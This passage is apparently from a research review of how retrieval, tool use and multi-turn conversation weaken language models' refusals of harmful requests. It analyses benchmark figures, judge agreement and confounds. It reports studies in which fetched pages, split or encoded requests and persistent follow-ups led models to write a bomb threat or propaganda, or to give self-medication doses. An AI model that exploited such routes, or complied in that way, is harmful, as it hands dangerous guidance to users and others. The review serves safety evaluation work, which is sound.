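To measure this, Indira Saravanan and Fraser took the 4,065 responses already labelled as refusals and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 sort them by the reason given. The two main labels, *safety refusal* and *insufficient-information refusal*, distinguish a model that is unwilling to answer from one that is unable to. Refusals for lack of information generally became more common with on-topic documents and still more common with random ones.

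Phi-4-14B refused the same question about causing deaths in two different ways. Without documents, it declined because the act would be harmful and suggested where to seek help. With random documents, it replied that the texts were about gardening and plant management and did not mention the subject. A judge would mark both responses safe, but the second gives no evidence that the model would refuse if a document contained the answer.

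The low rate with random documents is therefore a poor test of the long-input explanation. If unrelated text did weaken the model's tendency to refuse, the instruction to use only the documents could hide the effect. A better test would add random documents of the same length as the on-topic ones and let the model use what it learned in training.

Guardrails offer a rough comparison, because they only return a verdict and so can't decline to answer for lack of information. She et al. replaced relevant documents with random ones and measured how often the guardrails changed their verdicts on responses. In four of the five guardrails, the share of changed verdicts fell by only 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points, and in the fifth it did not fall. Unrelated text therefore still changed some verdicts, though classifying a response is a different task from writing one.

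The sorting of refusals also mislabeled some answers as insufficient-information refusals. Two human annotators checked 100 examples and agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 84% and 85% of them, compared with 92% agreement between themselves. Nearly all the disagreements were over responses that the annotators did not consider refusals, because the tested model apologized for having no suitable documents and then gave an informative answer. If the question was harmful, such an answer could be the same failure seen in Qwen.

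### Five models cannot settle whether capability helps

Indira Saravanan and Fraser found that when the documents contained the answers, models that were more accurate on harmless questions tended to be less accurate on harmful ones. The correlation across the five models was r = −0.70, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. They had expected models that are better at using documents to be more dangerous in this setting. They suggest that larger and more capable models may also have better safety training.

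The evidence for a general relationship is very weak. With five models, the usual 95% confidence interval for this correlation runs from about −0.98 to +0.48, so the data are compatible with a strong negative relationship, no relationship or a moderate positive one. The correlation is −0.50 without Phi-4-14B and −0.87 without Gemma-3-12B. The models' accuracy on the harmless questions also varies by less than ten percentage points, and the models come from five developers with different approaches to safety training. Phi-4-14B could be both capable and safe because Microsoft worked on both.

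The result shows that a model can read documents well and still withhold a harmful answer more than half the time. An and colleagues' rule that the safest model without retrieval is likely to be the safest with it also held here, since Phi-4-14B came first in both settings and Llama-3.1-8B second. The rule failed further down the ranking, where Qwen-2.5-7B was third safest without documents but the least safe with answer-bearing or on-topic ones.

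### The judge models often disagree

The three judges were Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI. Indira Saravanan and Fraser measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of responses on which two judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them says "unsafe". Chance agreement is high when unsafe responses are rare. Llama Guard 3 flagged 14.1% of all responses and WildGuard 19.6%, so

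pₑ = 0.141 × 0.196 + 0.859 × 0.804 ≈ 0.72

Two judges that flagged responses at random at these rates would agree 72% of the time. The kappa for this pair was 0.66, which corresponds to actual agreement of about 90%. The two pairs that include ShieldGemma had kappas of 0.47 and 0.48, or agreement of roughly 84% to 86%. Even at that level of agreement, the figures imply that ShieldGemma flagged only about 61% of the responses that Llama Guard 3 flagged. An and colleagues reported 85% agreement between their two judges without correcting for chance, so that figure might also correspond to a modest kappa.

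Much of the disagreement depends on the subject, as these unsafe-response rates across all models and conditions show.

| Subject | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard | At least two judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% | 19.8% |
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% | 13.0% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% | 21.5% |
| Assault | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% | 21.2% |
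| All subjects | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% | 17.4% |

ShieldGemma checks text for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content. It has no policy specifically on fraud, and it flagged almost no fraudulent advice. For fraud, the majority rule therefore required Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard to agree, which made it stricter than for weapons. Using ShieldGemma alone would have made these models look nearly harmless on fraud.

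The judges also missed some responses that conveyed the harmful content. Averaged over all models and conditions, about 24% of responses were accurate, but at least two judges flagged only 17%. Indira Saravanan and Fraser read some of the accurate responses that were not flagged and found two common types. Some described historical events or nonviolent crimes and probably should have been flagged. In others, the model gave the information but said it was for educational purposes, as Ministral-3-8B did in one example. This may be why Ministral-3-8B had the highest accuracy with answer-bearing documents while Qwen-2.5-7B had the highest judged harmfulness.

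The pattern across the four conditions was similar for all three judges and for accuracy. The choice of judge affects how harmful a model appears much more than it affects which documents appear to make the model more harmful.

### Why safe documents mattered more in the earlier study

An and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B gave more unsafe responses when it was given documents, and that most of its unsafe responses followed safe documents. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found no such increase from on-topic documents in its successor, Llama-3.1-8B. They used fewer questions, but that doesn't explain the difference, because an increase as large as the one An and colleagues measured would have meant about 30 additional unsafe responses among 346.

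A more likely explanation is that a "safe" document can still contain the answer. An and colleagues counted a document as unsafe if its text was harmful, whereas Indira Saravanan and Fraser sorted documents by whether they answered the question. The ones that did are ordinary Wikipedia articles, many of which An and colleagues' judges might have passed as safe. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) makes a related distinction by scoring web pages' relevance separately from their stance towards the harmful act.

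The two results are compatible if some of An and colleagues' safe documents contained useful parts of the answer. By the estimate in the previous section, about a quarter of the sets labelled safe would have to be mislabelled to explain the whole effect. It seemed unlikely that so many contained openly harmful text, but it is more plausible that a quarter included a fact that helped with the question. This would also fit An and colleagues' observation that models sometimes used harmless facts for harmful purposes.

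The documents also differed in how closely they matched the questions. BM25 picked paragraphs that shared the question's rarest words. The on-topic articles could be much less closely related. For one question about an incendiary weapon, they covered a rocket launcher, a mortar and non-lethal weapons. Documents that match the question less closely might have a smaller effect.

The questions probably contributed to the disagreement too. Without documents, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe responses to only 0.3% of An and colleagues' questions, so adding documents could hardly lower the rate. Claude wrote the newer questions around facts in an encyclopedia, and models answered more of them without documents. Llama-3.1-8B gave accurate harmful answers to 6.4%. An instruction to use only the documents could reduce that rate by keeping the model from using its own knowledge. An and colleagues also told their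 models to answer from the documents, so the instruction alone does not explain the disagreement, but its effect depends on how often the model already gives harmful answers without documents.

Differences between the judges could push the results in the same direction. An and colleagues used only Llama Guard 2, which was prone to false alarms. The majority vote in the newer study would have filtered out many of these, along with some responses that really were harmful. The models also differ, and Qwen-2.5-7B did behave much as one would expect from the earlier study. To find out how much each difference matters, someone would have to run the same models on both sets of questions, with the same judges, and label every document for harmful content and for whether it answers the question.

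## What changes when the model fetches the documents itself?

In the experiments of An and colleagues and of Indira Saravanan and Fraser, the documents were in the input before the model wrote anything. Many current products instead give the model a tool, such as a search engine or a program that loads web pages. The model writes a call to the tool, the product runs the call and adds the result to the input, and the model continues from there, often over many steps. Developers usually call a model that works this way an *agent*.

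A fixed RAG pipeline gives the model its instruction, documents and question together, as r = G(i + D + q). An agent that makes one call computes

a = G(i + q)

r = G(i + q + a + d)

where *a* is the call and *d* is the document that comes back. By the time the agent answers, it has already acted on the question. The document also comes after the question, whereas in the fixed pipeline it came before.

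Models generally refuse less as agents than they do without tools. But in the experiment that best separates the causes, most of the increase in harm came from having a relevant page, and less than a quarter came from the model fetching it.

### Agents that run their own searches

Yu and colleagues, whose Wikipedia agents refused less often than the underlying models, also tested two agents that search the open web. They used four small open models and GPT-4o-mini, most of which date from 2024 and are now outdated. These are the five models' average refusal rates on two sets of harmful requests.

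| | No retrieval | Wikipedia agent | First web agent | Second web agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 96.6% | 79.8% | 77.8% | 83.2% |
| Second set | 84.2% | 63.0% | 60.8% | 60.0% |

Almost all of the drop in safety on these requests occurred when models gained access to Wikipedia, although Yu and colleagues conclude that models become less safe as their access to outside sources broadens. Moving from Wikipedia to the web changed the averages by at most 3.4 percentage points, less than the margin of error for most individual models.

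They also report that agents often behave less safely than "uncensored" models without retrieval, which are copies with the refusal direction removed. This is true for many of their questions about social bias, but on the harmful requests, every agent refused at least slightly more often than the uncensored copy of its model.

In a further test with one small Llama model, retrieving a single document noticeably lowered refusals, and retrieving ten documents at each of four steps lowered them only a little more. A better search method didn't make the agent less safe, although it raised the share of relevant documents among the top five results from 16.8% to 49.7%. That share was measured on HoVer, a fact-checking dataset, so it is only weak evidence that the agent found more useful material for harmful requests.

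Instructions to consider safety before searching and again before answering restored some refusals. The Wikipedia agents' averages rose to 85.4% and 72.4%, still well below the rates without retrieval.

These agents chose whether to search, what to search for and how to use the results. Any of these choices could have changed their refusals, so a test of the effect of fetching itself has to hold the page constant.

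### The same page, delivered in different ways

*Relevance as a Vulnerability*, a May 2026 study by Aditya Nawal, Manit Baser and Mohan Gurusamy of the National University of Singapore, addresses this question. The researchers collected 1,405 real web pages related to 320 harmful requests from HarmBench. They saved a copy of each page so that every model received the same text, however it was delivered.

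The study tested eight open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, six of them from 2024. GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Its scores agreed fairly well with a human annotator's (kappa 0.74) and better with those of a second judge model, Gemini-2.5-Pro (0.89). Partial answers, such as general information with a warning, received scores in between, so the averages are not percentages of unsafe replies.

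| Condition | Order of the input | Mean harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No page | Request | 1.80 |
| Page placed in the input | Page, request | 2.47 |
| Page fetched for the harmful request | Request, fetch, page | 2.66 |
| Page fetched in an earlier, harmless turn | Fetch, page, request | 2.44 |

When the model fetched a page for the harmful request, the mean score was 0.86 higher than with no page. Placing the page in the input accounts for 0.67 of this increase, and having the model fetch it accounts for the remaining 0.19. The share of replies that scored 3 or more rose from 28.7% without a page to 47.1% when the model fetched one for the request.

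These averages probably understate the effect on dangerous requests. A quarter of the 320 requests are for copyrighted text, which the models often reproduced even without fetching a page. Their mean score on these requests was already 3.14, and fetching raised it only to 3.30. For the other three quarters, the published averages imply a rise from about 1.35 to about 2.5. Cybercrime requests had the largest increase, 1.50 points.

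### Commitment, or the order of the input?

Two-turn conversations were safer here than single-turn ones. When the models fetched the page in a harmless first turn and received the harmful request in the second, their mean score was 0.22 lower than when they fetched it and answered in a single turn. The score was lower for seven of the eight models. So an additional turn doesn't necessarily weaken refusal, and what the turn contains can matter more than the number of turns.

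Nawal and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call *commitment bias*, meaning that a model that has begun to help with a harmful request by fetching a page becomes less likely to refuse. They tested several other explanations, mostly on six of the models and with pages that directly provide what was requested. In that subset, fetching in an earlier turn lowered the mean by 0.29.

An extra turn might help merely by giving the model another chance to refuse. A control condition tested this by adding a harmless opening exchange while keeping the fetch and the harmful request together in the second turn. This lowered the mean by 0.10, about a third as much as putting them in separate turns did, and the reduction was statistically significant in only two models. Nearly half of the net reduction came from one model, Granite-3.1-8B, which had shown almost no commitment effect.

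The page might also lose influence as the conversation moves on. To test this, Nawal and colleagues put one or two harmless questions between the fetch and the harmful request. The first question lowered the mean by another 0.11 and the second by only 0.02, so further distance from the fetch seems to matter little after the first few messages.

Finally, they placed the page directly in the input but formatted it like the result of a tool call. The version with a real call scored higher in eight of nine models, and the average difference across all nine was about 0.17. The formatting therefore doesn't explain the difference.

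These controls do not rule out another explanation, that the model attends less to a harmful request when a long web page follows it. The request comes last both when the page is already in the input and when the model fetches it in an earlier turn, and these two conditions have almost identical scores, 2.47 and 2.44. The page comes last only when the model fetches it for the request, and that condition scores 2.66.

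An explanation based on input order also fits the control results. Harm stays high when the conversation opens with a harmless exchange, which leaves the page after the request, but stays low when extra questions come between the fetch and the request, which leaves the request at the end. A test could separate commitment from order by having the model fetch a page for a harmful request and then repeating the request after the page. If commitment is the cause, the repetition should make little difference.

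The two-turn version made the models more accurate as well as less harmful, at least on short factual questions. Seven models answered 94 harmless trivia questions each, with the relevant Wikipedia page available. They got 68.5% right when they fetched and answered together and 85.0% right when they fetched first. The lower harm in the two-turn version therefore did not come from reading the page poorly.

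Commitment bias also appears to shrink as models get larger. Among the four Qwen2.5 models, the gap between the two versions fell steadily from 0.41 at 3 billion parameters to 0.21 at 32 billion. This evidence comes from only one model family, released in 2024.

### Pages that oppose the harmful act

GPT-4 rated each page's stance from 1 to 5, as if the page were a reply to the harmful request. A level 1 page opposes the act, a level 2 page discusses it without providing what was requested, and a level 5 page directly provides what was requested. The table gives the mean harmfulness of replies when the model fetched the page for the request. It includes three models that Indira Saravanan and Fraser also tested.

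| Page | All eight models | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.02 | 1.76 |
| Opposes the act | 2.25 | 2.90 | 1.97 | 1.93 |
| Discusses it only | 2.73 | 3.62 | 2.42 | 2.15 |
| Partly provides the content | 2.71 | 3.48 | 2.61 | 2.05 |
| Mostly provides it | 2.71 | 3.61 | 2.51 | 1.99 |
| Directly provides it | 2.91 | 3.62 | 2.81 | 2.14 |
| Off-topic | 1.72 | 2.19 | 1.36 | 1.78 |

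Even pages that oppose the harmful act raised the mean from 1.80 to 2.25. Nawal and colleagues call this the *Safe Source Paradox*. In one case, Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat but wrote one after fetching a page on how to respond to such threats. In another, Llama-3.1-8B wrote propaganda after fetching an article that debunked it.

The effect is statistically clear in five of the eight models, but its average size is uncertain. The published confidence intervals are generally centered below the differences between the means. For Qwen2.5-32B, the mean is 0.18 higher with opposing pages, but the interval for the difference runs from −0.38 to +0.01. The midpoints of the eight intervals average about 0.26, compared with 0.45 for the difference between the means. One possible reason is that the intervals cover only requests that had an opposing page, while the mean without a page covers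 all requests.

Nawal and colleagues summarise the results with an additive formula:

ΔH = α + β · B + γ · (s − 1) / 4

ΔH is the increase in mean harmfulness compared with having no page, s is the page's stance, and B is 1 if the model fetched the page for the harmful request and 0 otherwise. The fetch effect β is 2.66 − 2.44 = 0.22, and the stance effect γ is 2.91 − 2.25 = 0.66. For an opposing page, s = 1 and the stance term is zero, so the increase of 0.45 is α + β. If fetching has the same effect at every stance, then α, the effect of having any page on the subject, is about 0.45 − 0.22 = 0.23.

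The largest rise in harm, 0.48, came between pages that oppose the act and pages that only discuss it, although the formula treats harm as rising evenly with each step in stance. Harm was no higher with pages that mostly provide the requested content than with pages that discuss the act, and only 0.18 higher with pages that provide the content directly.

The apparent conflict with Indira Saravanan and Fraser's finding that answer-bearing documents make by far the largest difference may come from what was measured. They measured whether the reply conveyed particular harmful facts, whereas GPT-4o's score measures how far the reply complies with the request. Many HarmBench requests also ask for writing that needs few facts from a page, such as a threat or a false news story. An on-topic page could make a model more willing to write these without making it better informed.

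The two studies agree more closely about individual models. Qwen2.5-7B was the one model that Indira Saravanan and Fraser found clearly more harmful with on-topic documents, and it shows the largest increase of the three here. Llama-3.1-8B barely changes in either study. Half of the eight models in the newer study are from the Qwen2.5 family, so this sensitive family weighs heavily in that study's averages.

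Part of the apparent effect of stance could come from other differences between the pages. Nawal and colleagues could deliver one page in several ways, but they had to use different pages for different stances, and those pages also vary in length, authority and vocabulary. They searched for pages with enabling material and found the opposing pages in the same searches. Some of these opposing pages combined warnings with practical detail, which was a common reason for disagreement over the labels.

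The instructions also differed between conditions. Whenever the model had an on-topic page, it was told to answer from that page, while the condition without a page contained only the request. The increase from 1.80 to 2.47 may therefore not be due to the page alone. An instruction to synthesise material might matter even if the page contains nothing dangerous, as An and colleagues suspected for ordinary RAG.

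### Off-topic pages remove most of the effect

When Nawal and colleagues replaced the relevant pages with off-topic ones, the mean fell to 1.72, slightly below the mean without a page. It was 1.70 for off-topic pages with an opposing stance. The models still fetched a page and were still instructed to answer from it, so neither the fetching nor the instruction is enough to weaken refusal.

The off-topic pages covered malware for cash machines, an illegal drug and a software vulnerability, and some contained detailed instructions. Dangerous text therefore made the models more compliant only when its subject matched the request. However, there were only 15 off-topic pages, and they were less varied than the relevant ones.

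As with the random documents in RAG-Safety-Bench, some of these low scores may come from replies where the model found no answer in the page. The harmfulness score doesn't separate these replies from refusals on safety grounds.

Nawal and colleagues tried to get closer to the cause by rewriting opposing pages. GPT-4o replaced the words connected with the harmful subject but kept the warnings and sentence structure. They then measured the probability that the reply would begin with a typical refusal token:

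P(refusal) = Σ p(t | input)

The sum runs over a fixed list of tokens t, such as the first word of an apology. For Qwen2.5-7B, this probability was 0.83 without a page, 0.18 with the original opposing page and 0.65 with the rewritten one. For Qwen2.5-14B, it was 0.92, 0.30 and 0.81. The subject of the page seems to matter more than its warnings.

The size of this difference is less reliable than its direction. Nawal and colleagues selected requests for which the opposing page had already raised the harmfulness score, which exaggerates the contrast. They report using 50 such requests per model from a pool of 100, but elsewhere count only 26 and 28 such requests in that pool. The token list also includes "I" and "Unfortunately", which could begin a reply about missing information as easily as a refusal.

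The harmful content seems to come mostly from the model. In the 26 and 28 cases where opposing pages raised the score, replies averaged 4.15 and 4.29, while the pages themselves scored only 2.35 and 1.93 on the same scale. The replies also tended to resemble, in wording, what the model wrote without a page after the researchers had removed its tendency to refuse, though this comparison covers only 25 cases across the two models. An and colleagues also observed that models sometimes supply harmful knowledge that the documents don't contain.

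### Smaller effects in commercial models

Nawal and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment on models accessed through commercial services. Most of these models date from 2023 to early 2025, and all are well behind the current frontier. These tests used only opposing pages.

| Model | Opposing page compared with no page | Fetching with the request compared with an earlier turn |
|---|---|---|
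| Gemini-2.5-Flash | +0.61 | +0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet (3.5, then 3.7) | +0.07 | +0.26 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | +0.39 | +0.08 |
| GPT-4 | +0.09 | +0.07 |
| o4-mini | +0.07 | +0.04 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.22 | −0.37 |

Opposing pages barely changed the scores of three of the models. An increase of 0.07 could mean that fewer than two replies in a hundred changed from full refusal to full compliance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.00 without a page, the lowest possible mean, so its score could not fall.

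The first column excludes copyright requests, on which opposing pages lowered the scores of both Gemini models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 by 1.75 to 3.38 points. Nawal and colleagues argue that these pages were about copyright enforcement instead of the requested work and so weren't really on topic. Their argument is reasonable, but including copyright requests at their one-quarter share would make the overall change negative for three of these models and close to zero for Gemini-2.5-Flash.

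DeepSeek-V3 shows the opposite of the commitment effect. Its replies scored at least 3 on 23.1% of requests when it fetched and answered together, and on 32.7% when it fetched in an earlier turn. With 281 requests, the difference is probably more than noise. Separating the two steps could therefore make a model less safe, so an operator who does this should test the particular model.

### Tools that bring in no new documents

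An agent can also use tools that only examine what the user has supplied. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested such tools with models that accept images as well as text. Each harmful request combined an image with a question. The tools could enlarge part of the image, read text in it, label its contents or run code on it.

The study tested eleven models, including several from 2026, on nearly 8,000 requests from three benchmarks. GPT-5.2 judged the replies and agreed with human annotators on 97 of 100. The *refusal failure rate*, the share of harmful requests that a model failed to refuse, rose from 40.7% to 47.7% in the six open models and from 22.1% to 26.3% in the five proprietary models.

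Every model did worse with tools on every benchmark, but some did much worse than others. GPT-5.4 rose from 14.6% to 16.8% and Claude Opus 4.7 from 20.8% to 25.5%, while GLM-5V-Turbo rose from 38.7% to 51.3%. A model that refuses well without tools can get worse with them, though it may remain much safer than others.

Because each model answered the same requests in both settings, Takehi and colleagues could count how often its decision changed. On one benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 228 requests without tools that it answered with them, and 96 changed in the opposite direction. McNemar's test compares these two numbers, b and c:

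χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (228 − 96)² / (228 + 96) ≈ 54

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The 96 cases also show that access to tools sometimes leads the model to refuse a request it had not refused before.

The counts don't always match the main results. For Qwen3-VL on another benchmark, they imply an increase of about 4.5 percentage points, while the reported rates differ by 16.0 points. Recalculating all the changes from the counts gives an average increase of about 5 points, compared with the reported 5.7. The overall finding still holds, but individual figures may not.

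Takehi and colleagues also checked whether the prompt caused the increase. Among the proprietary models, tool use added 4.2 points with the detailed prompt from the main experiment and 3.8 with a minimal one. Both prompts told the model to use tools, however, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of having tools from the effect of being told to use them.

In another control, a fake zoom tool returned the original image. The models failed to refuse about 34% of the time with either tool, so the failures didn't require new visual detail. This is consistent with the finding that off-topic web pages have little effect, because even the fake tool returned an image related to the harmful request.

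Takehi and colleagues suggest that tool results bury the harmful request in a longer input, an effect they call *context dilution*. Failures to refuse were more common after more tool calls, even among requests that the same model had refused without tools. But the causation may partly run the other way, because a model that is going to help may call several tools, while one that is going to refuse has little reason to call any.

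Their better test repeats the original question and image after the tool results, without mentioning safety. This reduced the refusal failure rate by 7.6% on average. If that is a relative reduction, it comes to roughly 3 percentage points, or about half of the increase from tools. The result suggests that the order of the input matters, which would also help explain why fetching a web page after a harmful request does more harm than fetching it before. The test isn't conclusive, though, because the researchers discarded the model's first answer, which gave it a second chance to refuse.

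### Whether the agent starts at all

In Nawal and colleagues' main experiment, the user names the page, so the model doesn't choose what to look for. An agent that decides for itself whether to search can refuse before it does. When the researchers gave eleven models harmful requests and an optional tool for loading pages, Qwen2.5-3B called the tool for 85.1% of the requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 26.7% and o4-mini for 1.4%. The prompt encouraged the models to consult the web, and the researchers didn't measure how the models would have answered. A model that seldom starts a harmful search has fewer chances to be influenced by the results, even if it would handle them badly.

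Agents that act on websites have shown much larger changes. In *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025) tested whether refusal learned in chat carries over to browser agents. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), the attack success rate for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was 12% in chat and 74% as a browser agent given direct requests. In a harder test with requests reworded by people, Kumar and colleagues found that agents using GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful behaviours, and agents using o1-preview, another 2024 model, pursued 63.

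The 62-point increase for GPT-4o is far larger than the changes that Takehi and colleagues measured in newer models, but the age of the models is not the only difference between the experiments. A browser agent carries out tasks by clicking through pages, and its failures are actions. Refusal training that consists mainly of questions and answers may transfer poorly to such tasks, whatever the pages contain.

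Some agents also retrieve records of their own past tasks when a similar task comes up. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) examined cases in which such records changed a response from safe to unsafe. Some of the records were harmless in themselves, such as how to light something in a household setting, but became dangerous when the agent applied them to a sensitive task. The researchers attribute this partly to the fact that the records describe actions to carry out, which encourages the agent to act when it should refuse.

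## Does refusal hold when a request is spread over several turns?

An extra turn does not by itself weaken refusal. In Nawal and colleagues' experiments with web pages, most models were safer when a harmless turn came before the harmful request. However, in a large 2026 test with fixed user messages, eight models usually gave a safe first reply but later gave unsafe medical guidance in 61% of those conversations.

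The users in that test also changed how they asked. When researchers split a user's text into several messages without changing it, the average effect was small, and its direction is uncertain.

### The same text in one message or several

A fair comparison of single-turn and multi-turn formats needs requests that mean the same thing in both. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, 2025) considers mappings that pair each input in one set with exactly one input in another, such as a request in a single message with the same request split over several. It calls a mapping *structural* if the two inputs in every pair have the same meaning and are equally harmful. Researchers can establish that the meaning is the same by specifying a transformation that reasonably preserves it or by measuring the similarity of the two texts with a language model.

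Now let s(x) be 1 if the model responds safely to input x and 0 otherwise. The model is safe with respect to M if, for every pair,

s(x) = s(M(x))

A consistent model must respond safely to both versions of a request or to neither. A model that answered every harmful request in both versions would meet this requirement, so unsafe-response rates are still needed to tell whether a consistent model is safe.

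Broomfield and colleagues tested now-outdated models from 2023 and 2024. They wrote each of 4,136 harmful instructions both as a scripted conversation and as a single message containing all the user's text. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1, and any score above 0 counted as a successful attack. On average, attacks succeeded for 21.0% of instructions as single messages and 24.1% as conversations.

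The two formats differed more in which requests succeeded. For Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful requests worked only as a conversation and 8.3% only as a single message, so half of the successes violated the definition. A comparison of averages would miss most of this, because successes in only one format cancel those in only the other.

These percentages may rest on few cases. They exactly match 5 and 1 out of 12 successes, though any multiple of 12 would also fit. With only 12 successes, chance could easily produce a split of five to one. With 24, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as ten to two only about 4% of the time.

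The results for individual models also cast doubt on the average. Broomfield and colleagues report results for five models, each asked to reply in three unusual output formats. If every model and output format counts equally, the average success rate is 37% for single messages and 26% for conversations, the opposite of the overall result. The other three models can't explain this, because even if no single message had worked on them, the single-message average across all eight would be 23%, above the published 21.0%. The published averages must therefore weight the results differently, and a three-point difference that depends on the weighting is weak evidence about whether conversations are more dangerous.

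### When the model does not understand the request

Broomfield and colleagues encoded parts of the requests, so a model had to decode a request before it could help or refuse. A score of 0 covers both a refusal and a failure to decode the request, so a model that lost track of a request split over several messages would count as safe.

In one of the largest differences, the attack success rate against GPT-4 for one output format fell from 58% in single messages to 4% in conversations. GPT-4 may have recognised the harm more easily in a conversation, or it may have failed to produce what the user asked for. The second explanation is plausible because Graf and colleagues found that models also tend to give worse replies to harmless questions in conversation.

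Splitting a request could make it harder for a model to recognise as harmful, but also harder to carry out. These effects would push the success rate in opposite directions, so an average change near zero could hide both. Separating them would require a matched set of harmless requests, split in the same way, to measure how often each model still understands the task. Understanding also matters for the remedy Broomfield and colleagues propose, rewriting unusual inputs as plain English before checking whether the model refuses them.

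Both versions contain the same user text, but in a conversation the model's replies come between the parts of that text. Rearranging the user's text cannot hold those replies constant.

### When the user keeps asking

Scripted conversations can also test whether a model keeps refusing when the user returns to the subject. *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) does this for medical self-treatment. A Qwen model drafted 500 scripts of three user messages each, and two physicians reviewed them. In the first message, the user describes a serious medical condition, says they intend to treat it without a doctor, and asks for guidance on medication. The next two messages pursue the same aim in other words, for example as a general or educational question, and the user never withdraws the plan.

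Eight models received the same 500 scripts, which gave 4,000 conversations and 12,000 replies. GPT-4o labelled each reply using the conversation up to that point. A reply was unsafe if it recommended or confirmed a drug, gave a dose, proposed a usable alternative or helped the user obtain the medicine. A warning in the same reply did not change the label. An intermediate label, "leaky", covered replies that disclosed relevant information about medication but did none of these things.

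| Model | First reply unsafe | Second reply unsafe | Third reply unsafe | Any reply unsafe | Unsafe later, after a safe first reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 14.8% | 25.8% | 12.0% | 35.6% | 24.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.2% | 40.4% | 21.4% | 49.0% | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 52.0% | 34.6% | 58.8% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.4% | 65.8% | 56.0% | 74.2% | 67.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 33.8% | 72.2% | 59.6% | 80.8% | 70.9% |
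| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 24.8% | 73.4% | 71.0% | 86.6% | 81.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.0% | 83.4% | 83.4% | 90.6% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 91.2% | 86.4% | 97.2% | 96.2% |
| All models | 26.4% | 63.0% | 53.1% | 71.6% | 61.4% |

Every model did worse in its second reply than in its first. Each of the first three columns covers one reply per conversation, so the difference doesn't come from counting several replies together.

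The last column covers only the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe reply. Of these, 1,789 later became unsafe, 1,565 at the second turn and 224 at the third. Those 224 were only 17% of the 1,350 conversations that were still safe after the second turn. A steady erosion of refusal would not produce this pattern. But the conversations that were still safe probably involved the more cautious models and the clearer cases, so the lower rate at the third turn doesn't mean that refusal recovered.

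A model's rate of unsafe first replies only roughly predicted how often it failed later in the conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave fewer unsafe first replies than GPT-5.4 Mini, but after a safe first reply it failed in 96.2% of conversations, compared with 70.9% for GPT-5.4 Mini. This reversal occurred in four of the 28 pairs of models.

### Why the any-turn and final-turn rates differ

The last reply was unsafe in 53.1% of the conversations, but 71.6% contained an unsafe reply somewhere. Let yₜ be 1 if the reply at turn t is unsafe and 0 otherwise. For a single conversation,

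final-turn result = y₃

any-turn result = max(y₁, y₂, y₃)

Once a reply has been unsafe, the any-turn result can't return to 0. The any-turn rate is therefore at least as high as the rate at any single turn, and it can only stay the same or rise as the conversation gets longer, whereas the final-turn rate can rise or fall.

In TAF-MED, 2,864 conversations contained an unsafe reply, and 2,122 of them ended with one. Of the other 742, 495 had an unsafe second reply and a safe third one. The remaining 247 either had an unsafe second reply and a leaky third one or were unsafe only at the start.

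Grok 4.3's result depends heavily on the measure. Its failure rate fell slightly over the conversation, from 14.8% to 12.0%, when judged by its last reply, but more than doubled, to 35.6%, when judged by whether it ever gave unsafe guidance. For this kind of harm, the any-turn rate better measures what the user received, because the user still has the name of a drug even if the model later refuses. The final-turn rate is more useful for testing whether a model can recover after a mistake.

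Differences in the questions may also have caused the drop at the third turn. Among conversations with a safe first reply, the share of unsafe second replies ranged from 21.5% when the follow-up asked about obtaining the medicine to 79.9% when it sounded like a request for information. If more of the third messages were openly practical, the models would have looked safer without any change in their behavior.

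### How much of this is weaker refusal?

The follow-ups in TAF-MED are unsafe to answer because of something the user said earlier, and they are not parts of the original request. Many would be acceptable questions from a user who had not announced a plan to self-treat. The models may therefore have been as willing to refuse as before but given that announcement too little weight. Jamil and Schmitt consider their results consistent with this explanation, but they did not test it.

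One test could put all three messages into a single prompt, as Broomfield and colleagues did. If the models then refused, the division into turns would explain why they had answered earlier, whereas if they still answered, the explanation would be the softer wording. Another test could give every model the same safe first reply. In TAF-MED each model continued from its own, so a model that had declined vaguely was in a different position from one that had clearly explained the danger.

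The standard is also strict. Much of what counts as unsafe is ordinary medical knowledge, such as the usual treatment for an infection, and the benchmark does not measure whether anyone would act on it. A 63.0% unsafe rate for such information doesn't mean the models would provide weapon instructions as readily.

GPT-4o's labels are fairly reliable. Two physicians checked 400 conversations without seeing the model names or GPT-4o's labels, and GPT-4o agreed with their final labels on 94.3% of the replies. On this sample, GPT-4o found an unsafe reply in 66.0% of conversations and the physicians found one in 70.5%, so the published rates are probably slightly too low.

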